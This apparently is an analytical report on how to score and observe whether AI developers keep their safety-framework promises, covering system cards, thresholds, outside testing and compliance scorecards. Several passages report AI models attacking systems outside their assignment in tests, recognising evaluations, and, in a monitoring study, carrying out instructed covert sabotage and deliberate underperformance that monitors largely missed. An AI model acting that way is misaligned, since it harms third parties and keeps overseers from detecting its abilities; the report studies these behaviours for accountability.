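Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August 2026, so the next one is due by February 2027. If it doesn't appear by then, Anthropic will have broken its commitment. Precise deadlines make even trivial lapses visible. The three-day delay that Anthropic reported could be identified only because its policy at the time set an interval of three months.

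The promise is less exact about content. Anthropic's executives decide whether an internal model is risky enough to include, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they left one out. A coder should therefore mark the publication date as checkable and the coverage of internal models as only partly checkable.

Anthropic added the sentence about pausing in April 2026 to clarify that it remained free to pause. Because the sentence does not require a pause, nobody outside Anthropic could show that the company broke it. If Anthropic carried on at full speed, it could say that it had considered a pause and decided against one.

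A company may still take an action that its policy leaves to its discretion. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A forecaster who read the policy in July might have raised her estimate of the chance of a voluntary pause. But the discretionary sentence gave no date or trigger, and it would have been equally consistent with no pause. A low score for firmness means that the text gives little information about what the company will do, not that the company is predicted to do nothing.

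Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary wording, such as "as appropriate", in their statements about pausing, where it matters most, and that executives usually keep the final decision. Companies also promise to develop protections later instead of naming them now. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because nobody knows which protections will work on models that don't exist yet, and a company that commits too early may be stuck with the wrong ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility suits a policy meant to help a company learn, but it works much less well in a policy meant to let outsiders hold the company to account.

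Some discretion is hard to spot because it is in the condition that triggers a commitment. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters Meta has listed. If a competitor's model already enabled the same disaster, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, and continue development. A coder who fills in the trigger field has to notice this and record that checking the promise requires knowledge of other companies' models.

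### Strict promises and clear promises

Strictness is how much a promise requires of the company, and clarity is how easily an outsider can tell whether the company kept it. Counting how many of the seven fields a clause fills in measures clarity but hardly measures strictness, because even a promise to do something trivial on the first of every month would fill in all seven.

OpenAI's promise to halt has the opposite problem. Stopping work on its most advanced model could set the company back months, so the promise is strict. But as the three readings of the promise showed, an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept it.

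A number makes a threshold clearer but not necessarily stricter. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for this precision. But some of the danger might arrive before progress has been that fast for that long. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for having thresholds even if it has set them too high to catch dangerous models in time.

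A policy can also score higher on their scale by giving more detail, even if its commitments are no stricter or clearer. Amazon earned the highest score for keeping model weights secure, 74%, largely because it spent nearly three pages describing its security systems, including the encryption standards it uses. That information is useful, but describing a system doesn't commit a company to keeping it.

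A forecaster should want separate scores for strictness and clarity. A clear, modest promise allows an accurate forecast, but about something minor. A strict promise covers more important conduct, but the company has more reason to break or rewrite it. When GovAI assessed Anthropic's new policy, it concluded that being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow in practice. That seems right for forecasting, because a strict promise that the company will abandon under pressure misleads anyone who relies on it, while a weaker one that it will keep is at least informative. The weaker promise doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, however.

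### Choosing the weights

Combining 65 scores into one requires deciding how much each criterion counts. Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. Cukierman and colleagues had done much the same for central banks, using the weights that seemed most plausible to them.

Some of the results are debatable. Because each dimension counts for a quarter of the score, the nine criteria on identifying risks carry as much weight as the 21 on treating them. Multiplying out the published weights shows that covering the standard list of risks is worth 5% of the total, while a policy of halting development when protections fall short is worth 3.25%. Giving more credit for breadth than for a commitment to halt resembles the problem with exclusive competence, where scorers of regulators counted the breadth of an agency's powers as part of its independence.

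The ranking also depends on the weights. If we leave out governance and weight the other three dimensions equally, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 drops from third to fifth. Anthropic stays ahead only if governance counts for more than about 19% of the total. Cohere and Naver rank low with or without governance. Publishing the results under several sets of weights would show readers which differences hold up when the weights change.

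Hanretty and Koop avoided choosing weights themselves by estimating them from the data, with items that had higher discrimination counting for more. That works with 175 agencies and a couple of dozen items, but not with twelve companies and 65 criteria. Even with more companies, the weights would reflect which provisions tend to occur together, so a provision that does nothing for safety could get a high weight and one that could prevent a disaster could get a low one.

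### Distance from an ideal

One objection to scoring AI companies by the standards of aviation and nuclear power is that those industries have had decades to develop their methods. For example, one criterion is whether a company states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. All twelve companies scored zero on it, perhaps because no one yet knows how to estimate the probability that a new model will contribute to an event such as a biological attack. On this view, a score of 18% shows how far a company is from an ideal rather than how much it has committed to.

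An earlier assessment shows how much the choice of criteria matters. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies in 2023 with 42 practices that the British government had just published. They gave a policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82% and Meta 48%. Both companies scored less than half as much in the SaferAI assessment, but it used different criteria and examined different documents, so the lower scores are not evidence that the companies now promise less.

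Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose an "aspirational benchmark". Regulators, investors and the public may expect safety frameworks to offer the kind of assurance they get in other dangerous industries, and companies can't close gaps that nobody has pointed out. They agree that low scores may be natural in a young field, but argue that AI companies can't wait to learn from accidents as other industries did, because some might be irreversible. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

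This is a good answer to whether the policies are adequate, but for predicting conduct, the differences between companies matter much more than their distance from the ideal. Taking ten points off every company's score would not change how well the scores predict conduct. In the SaferAI assessment, all twelve companies scored zero on three criteria, which together make up about 3% of the total. These criteria lower every score without helping to tell the companies apart. A criterion that every company meets is just as unhelpful. In 2023, all six companies met the British recommendation to conduct research that advances AI safety, which the reviewers suspected was too vague.

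A company that adopted the best existing version of every provision would score 54%. This is a more practical benchmark, because at least one real company has already written each of those provisions. Companies could gain the most from borrowing in governance, where the best provisions add up to 75% and the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis, the best provisions add up to only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves are missing.

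The 54% figure may still overstate what a leading developer could promise and keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it faces less pressure to carry them out.

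## Observing what companies do

To test whether policies predict conduct, researchers also have to observe the conduct. Most of it takes place on computers that outsiders can't inspect, so they have to rely on indirect signs. The table lists six that researchers could record for each major model.

| Indicator | What it shows | Who produces the evidence | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the system card relative to release | Whether the company had written up its tests when it released the model | The company, but anyone can check the date | A punctual card may be thin, or may describe an earlier model |
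| Promised tests that the company ran | Whether it looked for the dangers it had named | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The tests may be too easy, or the model may recognise them as tests |
| Safeguards in place when a model crossed a threshold | Whether the company accepts the cost of its own rules | Mostly the company | The company decides when a model has crossed and which safeguards are enough |
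| Outside evaluators' access and time | Whether people the company doesn't employ could look for problems | The company and the evaluators | A few days with a restricted version counts as "external testing" |
| Safeguards on models used only inside the company | Whether precautions apply where no customer can see them | The company, unless something goes wrong in public | Outsiders learn mainly of failures that have a victim |
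| Treatment of safety staff | Whether people whose job is to object can do so | The company, its staff and journalists | Confidentiality hides the reasons for departures, and quiet may mean obedience |

Anyone can look up when a system card was published, but only OpenAI knows whether it encrypted a model's weights in August. A researcher should therefore record the source of each fact and separate what a company reports about itself from what others have observed. Otherwise a company could raise its conduct score just by describing itself favorably.

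### Late cards, and cards for another model

A system card's delay is the number of days from the public's first access to a model until the card is published. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a card. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. If the reply was accurate, Google had done the tests and was only late in reporting them. But until a card is published, outsiders can't tell a company that reports late from one that skipped the tests.

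OpenAI had a similar lapse early in 2025, when it published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after release. It was on time with a later model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, whose announcement of 5 November 2026 links to a system card.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card and published one dated 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied to critics on X that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not signed the 2023 White House pledge to report publicly on such tests, so the missing card did not break that promise. It still counts as conduct, because users spent six weeks with a leading model and no published account of its risks.

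A model card that covers the wrong model is harder to spot than a missing one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, published in November 2025, describes Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro for difficult problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

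The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

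A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that Google said the core of the new model had debuted in Deep Think the week before. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first reply, and it suggests that people used a new model for seven days while Google pointed them to the evaluation of an old one. The jump in the score is weaker evidence of a new model, because Deep Think is designed to get better answers out of a model at the time of use and could beat the ordinary setting with the same model.

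Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate, if its second reply was accurate, but outsiders had no published result for the model available to them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation, which is reasonable for methods but wouldn't be for results.

A researcher who tracked releases by product name would have recorded no lapse, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card came out on time and Deep Think looked like an existing product. A better method would be to start a new record whenever a company reports a large rise in performance, whatever it calls the product.

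Even a card published on time and for the right model can change after release. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart comparing how often different models reason about being graded, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. The additions made the card more candid, but people who decided in the first few days whether to use Astra had read a less candid version. Saving a copy on release day would let researchers score what the company had disclosed when those people were deciding.

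### Tests, and the people who run them

Whether a company ran a promised test is a yes-or-no fact, but different tests that would all count as a "yes" can lead to opposite conclusions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a nearly impossible hacking task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. Astra did not try to in any run.

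The UK's AI Security Institute then tested Astra for the same kind of behaviour in simulated hard cyber evaluations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, for example by inserting malicious code into an open-source project. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. No real systems were at risk.

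The two results are compatible, because the tasks differed. But with only OpenAI's test, a reader would have put the rate at zero.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A company can therefore run every test it promised and still learn little about its model's alignment.

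Apollo's second reason for caution was that it had only three days, with high-volume access to Astra and its visible reasoning for two of them. The UK institute also reported limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI published both limitations in its own card, which makes this evidence better than the usual statement that "external experts" tested a model.

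OpenAI's framework promises outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". This gives OpenAI so much discretion that recording whether it kept the promise would be useless. It would be more informative to record how many days each evaluator had, how close the tested version was to the final one, whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning or switch off its safeguards, and whether the evaluator was free to publish.

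### Why crossing a threshold is so informative

Most of these indicators concern actions that are fairly easy for a company, such as writing a document or lending a model to testers. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company can be required to delay its best product while competitors carry on. Until then, a company that means to keep its promise and one that would drop it behave identically, so observers may not be able to tell them apart, even after years.

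Suppose every company has promised to pause when a model crosses a threshold, and half of the companies are reliable. A reliable company pauses 90% of the time, and an unreliable one pauses 30% of the time for reasons of its own. An observer who sees a pause should raise the probability that the company is reliable from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. An observer who sees no pause should lower it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 12.5%. In this example, a broken promise changes the estimate by 37.5 percentage points and a kept one changes it by 25.

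A pause is weaker evidence of reliability if something else would have forced it anyway. If an accident in the same month makes even unreliable companies pause 80% of the time, a pause raises the probability that a company is reliable only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

xAI supplied an unusually clean case of a company carrying on. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent. The objection is sound, and an exception that a company announces only when it needs one is poor evidence that it will follow the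 rule next time.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in at 49%, just inside the limit. Perhaps xAI had made the model more honest because of the rule, which is what a threshold is for. It could also have trained the model to do well on that one test. A second honesty test, which xAI had no reason to prepare for, would help to distinguish the two.

Researchers see only the threshold crossings that companies declare. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But if some companies give in to that pressure and others don't, the honest companies will account for most of the recorded crossings and most of the recorded lapses. Researchers should treat "no threshold crossed" as a claim by the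 company and compare it with what outside testers found.

### OpenAI at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most fully documented public case of a company reaching its own highest threshold. After evidence built up over a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. It told the public a day later and released the model 28 days after reaching that conclusion.

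The table compares the main requirements of the April 2025 framework with what OpenAI reports and what others can check.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reports doing | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, and held back some large training runs until 28 August | The dates of the announcements, but not which work stopped or when |
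| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted weights, monitoring of all agentic use | Very little |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitors, vetting for advanced cyber work | Some of it, since users and researchers can probe the released model |
| Publish the scope and results of its tests, its reasoning and its safeguards | System card on the day of release | That the card exists and covers these topics, but not whether it left anything important out |
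| Use outside testers if OpenAI finds it warranted and feasible | Tests by the UK institute, Apollo, Irregular (cybersecurity) and SecureBio (biology), among others | The testers' findings, as long as they are free to correct OpenAI's account |

Whether a selective pause satisfies a promise to "halt further development" depends on how the promise is read. OpenAI says that the larger runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but without the original schedule, outsiders can't tell whether that delay was a day or two or most of the summer.

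The Hugging Face break-in was a reason to pause even without the framework, so the case resembles the 53% calculation more than the 75% one. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August is somewhat better evidence that the framework mattered. The company publicly applied one of the framework's categories to an unreleased model before it was sure the model belonged there. An unreliable company could have kept testing quietly until after the launch.

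Outside evidence is mixed on whether Astra can defeat well-defended systems unaided, as the Critical rating requires. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser, and after 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

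Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI's experts let Astra search the web and run up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access.

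Irregular's results alone would not have established that Astra was Critical. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating partly on evidence that only its own staff had seen, even though doing so set back its schedule somewhat. That counts in OpenAI's favour, though a reputation for unmatched hacking ability also has commercial value. OpenAI says it has reported the flaws to the affected software makers, so outsiders may be able to check part of the claim once the makers publish fixes.

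Outsiders can check much less about whether the safeguards were good enough. The card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private in part because the details could help attackers. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since outsiders can disagree with OpenAI's judgement but can't show that it missed a stated level.

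In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. This was an expectation, not a promise, but the update would have been the natural place to set a Critical standard in advance. Readers can easily check whether it came in time by comparing the dates of published versions with 6 August. A separate allegation, that OpenAI broke California law by releasing Astra without certain risk ratings, concerns another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that it was confident it had complied.

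### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Staff give these models access to the company's code and computers. A model that misbehaves there could disable monitoring or copy its own weights without any customer noticing. OpenAI's framework requires protections against misalignment (harmful behaviour that nobody asked for) before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity.

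That requirement first applied in February 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. But on page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

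The framework's text mostly supports the critics. Its table of thresholds lists the requirement for High models without any condition. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, so OpenAI's reading has some basis. But under that reading, the safeguard depends on an ability that OpenAI couldn't reliably measure, so it would be hard to say when the safeguard was due. The framework is also public, but outsiders would not have known that the safeguards were missing if OpenAI had not mentioned it on page 29.

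OpenAI describes many more safeguards for Astra. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and OpenAI restricted staff access for an initial period before making it widely available to them as a coding agent. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of every Astra model that uses tools, and can alert people who can stop the work. The improvement since February looks real, but Astra had a higher rating and followed a serious accident, so the improvement is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat the next model rated High.

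A company can also have a monitor that doesn't work well, and the card is unusually frank about this. OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret acts of sabotage in a copy of its internal systems, such as starting an unmonitored model. A specialised monitor with a full view caught nearly all of them, but the production system sometimes failed to give them the top priority that alerts the security team. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous knowledge, and the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI found no sign that Astra had a wider plan of its own. But a model that hid its abilities could keep a company from noticing that the model had crossed a threshold, which would make the most informative indicator unreliable.

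Outsiders are most likely to learn that a company's internal safeguards failed when the failure harms someone outside the company, as it did Hugging Face. A model that deleted a company's own test records would have produced no comparable public evidence. In a count of known incidents, companies that contained their failures will therefore look like companies that had none.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

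On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

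As with central bank governors, the number of departures means little without the reasons for them. If the three safety researchers who left OpenAI shared information that would have gotten any employee fired, the case concerns confidentiality and is no evidence about safety. If OpenAI punished them for being open with an evaluator, it damaged two of the indicators, because outside testers depend on staff to tell them where to look.

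Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To find out, an investigator would need the wording of the policy, the messages to METR, whatever agreement governed METR's access, and evidence of how OpenAI treated employees who were careless with similar information about products. OpenAI holds most of this, and METR could supply some of it.

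In its framework, OpenAI promises that any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework through an internal policy, and that it will track and investigate those concerns. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These promises don't clearly cover conversations with an outside evaluator, so OpenAI could have kept them even if the researchers' account is entirely correct.

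Until more evidence appears, an analyst should code the dismissals as disputed and check whether the results depend on which account is used. The dismissed researchers' fear about open disagreement is easier to test than the reasons they were fired. An analyst could anonymously survey OpenAI's remaining safety staff on whether they would still take a concern to an outside evaluator, then repeat the survey a year later to see whether the answers had changed.

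## What scorecards of kept promises have found

Few outsiders have scored how well AI developers keep their promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), assessments of compliance with safety frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and nobody carries out standardised audits. The most detailed scorecard covers an older set of promises, the eight commitments companies made to the White House.

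### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 signatories. They took each question from the wording of the commitments and wrote criteria for a "yes". To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection did so.

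The researchers scored companies only on evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside research. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September, perhaps because the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

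| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Some questions were much easier than others. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they gave the institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

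Wang and colleagues give the mean as 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website, 54% in the paper's own abstract and 53.3% in the results. The 53.3% figure matches the item-by-item scores in their longer version of the paper, where the companies earned 256 of the 480 points.

The score for the security of model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The higher figure includes the full three points for Palantir, which received them automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points with Palantir's three and 8 without them, which leaves 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The lower figure is more informative because Palantir had not shown that it protected any weights.

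### Silence scored as failure

A company can get a zero for saying too little as well as for breaking a promise. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero on internal red-teaming because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Anthropic had described its tools for managing access but got a zero on restricting access to model weights because it had not said that the tools did this.

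Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. On the seven questions about that commitment, publishing nothing is a failure, so the 64% average is a reasonable estimate of the fulfilment rate. On the other 23 questions, a company that published nothing may still have kept its promise. If a third of all 224 zeros were for promises that companies had kept, the overall average would rise from 53% to 69%.

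The problem is most serious for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. The 11 companies that scored zero may have neglected security or may not have disclosed what they did. Secrecy probably doesn't explain every zero, because for each of the three security questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The others could probably have done the same, and later proposals for standard disclosures are based partly on the hope that companies can publish this much.

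When a scorecard treats silence as failure, a company with a large policy staff that documents everything will also score higher than an equally careful company that documents less.

### Points for products that don't exist

The highest average, 92.2% for watermarking, overstates how well the companies did. The commitment concerns audio and visual content, and eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce any. Wang and colleagues gave these companies all four points by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

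The automatic points also change the comparison between companies. Without the questions that didn't apply, Anthropic falls from 80% (24 of 30) to 77% (20 of 26), level with Google. Nvidia falls from 50% to 42%. Palantir, which had seven automatic points (four for watermarking and three for model weights), falls from 47% to 30%.

Apple, by contrast, did have audio and visual models, but it earned none of the four watermarking points. Without those models, it would have scored 27% instead of 13%, even if it had done nothing more to keep its promises.

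An automatic pass inflates a score, just as counting a promise to halt as kept does when no model has reached the threshold. Leaving such items out of both the points earned and the points available solves the problem and would have lowered the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

The researchers scored inapplicable promises inconsistently. They note that the commitment on model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models, but they gave only Palantir automatic points for it.

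### Credit despite contrary evidence

Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a step that fitted a commitment even if the company also acted against that commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although it also encrypts messages end to end, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. The researchers chose this rule to keep the baseline consistent across companies. They also doubted whether a commitment as vague as "protecting children" means much.

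The rule is defensible for a promise this vague, since weighing encryption against a partnership would require judging the value of privacy. But a company can get a "yes" for one helpful action even if its record is harmful on balance. Excluding journalism and outside research makes this more likely, because companies rarely publish evidence against themselves.

The scorecard could miss rushed safety testing. Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a whistleblower's account, first reported in the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still earned every point for red-teaming. The two findings are compatible because the points rest largely on the system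 card for a later model, o1. But a rushed test of o1 could have earned the same points.

The two sources conflict more directly on OpenAI's bug bounty, its programme of rewards for people who report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the programme excluded issues with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues, citing a document from 2023, gave OpenAI the point because it had expanded the programme to include them. Perhaps the programme covered only some model issues. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was so vague that a bounty excluding many model issues would arguably comply. He found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly.

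That conclusion sounds more favourable than an average of 53%, but the same conduct could pass Stein-Perlman's test and fail the one used by Wang and colleagues. Stein-Perlman judged whether a company had complied with loose wording, while Wang and colleagues required public proof on each of 30 points.

### How often two scorers agreed

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). They described this as substantial agreement, but two people guessing on yes-or-no questions would also agree fairly often.

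If each scorer independently gave points at random 53% of the time, the rate in the final scores, both would give a point on 28% of items (0.53 × 0.53) and both would withhold it on 22% (0.47 × 0.47). They would therefore agree on about 50% of items by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the scorers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

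κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly considered moderate. Krippendorff's alpha has the same zero point and maximum, and Hanretty and Koop's check of regulators' survey answers scored 0.79 on it.

The calculation assumes that both scorers started with the 53% rate found in the final scores. One may have been stricter than the other, but this makes little difference, because kappa must lie between about 0.46 and 0.54 if the later discussion changed only the 117 items on which they had disagreed.

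Each company's two scorers disagreed on an average of seven items, equivalent to 24 percentage points of its score. All four researchers discussed these items before settling the final scores, which are probably more reliable than either scorer's first attempt. But a different team might have scored many of the disputed items differently. OpenAI's one-item lead over Anthropic therefore means very little, though disagreement between scorers couldn't plausibly account for its 21-item lead over Apple.

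Kappa measures only how much scorers agree when they score the same evidence. If two scorers both followed a rule that undocumented red-teaming earns a zero, they would agree perfectly on a zero for Salesforce, even if Salesforce had done the red-teaming.

### Broader grades for nine companies

An all-or-nothing standard needs fewer fine judgments but gives less information. The Midas Project (2025) reported in February that most of the 16 original signatories of the Seoul pledge, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of it. All 16 White House signatories would also have failed by this standard, since none had a perfect score.

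The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, journalism, outside research and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

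Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise and gave each company one grade per area. They decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

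| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
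| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's grade appears as a C+ in one passage of the index, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

These grades do not measure the share of promises that companies kept. The grade for safety frameworks reflects the quality of the written policy, and the grade for existential safety depends partly on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades for risk assessment and current harms are closer to measures of conduct. Risk assessment covers the tests that companies actually carry out, and current harms covers safety benchmarks, known incidents and military use.

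Even the leading companies had gaps in their testing. None had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

### Whether commitments are an "unreliable proxy"

The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, these companies' policies are weak evidence of what they will do.

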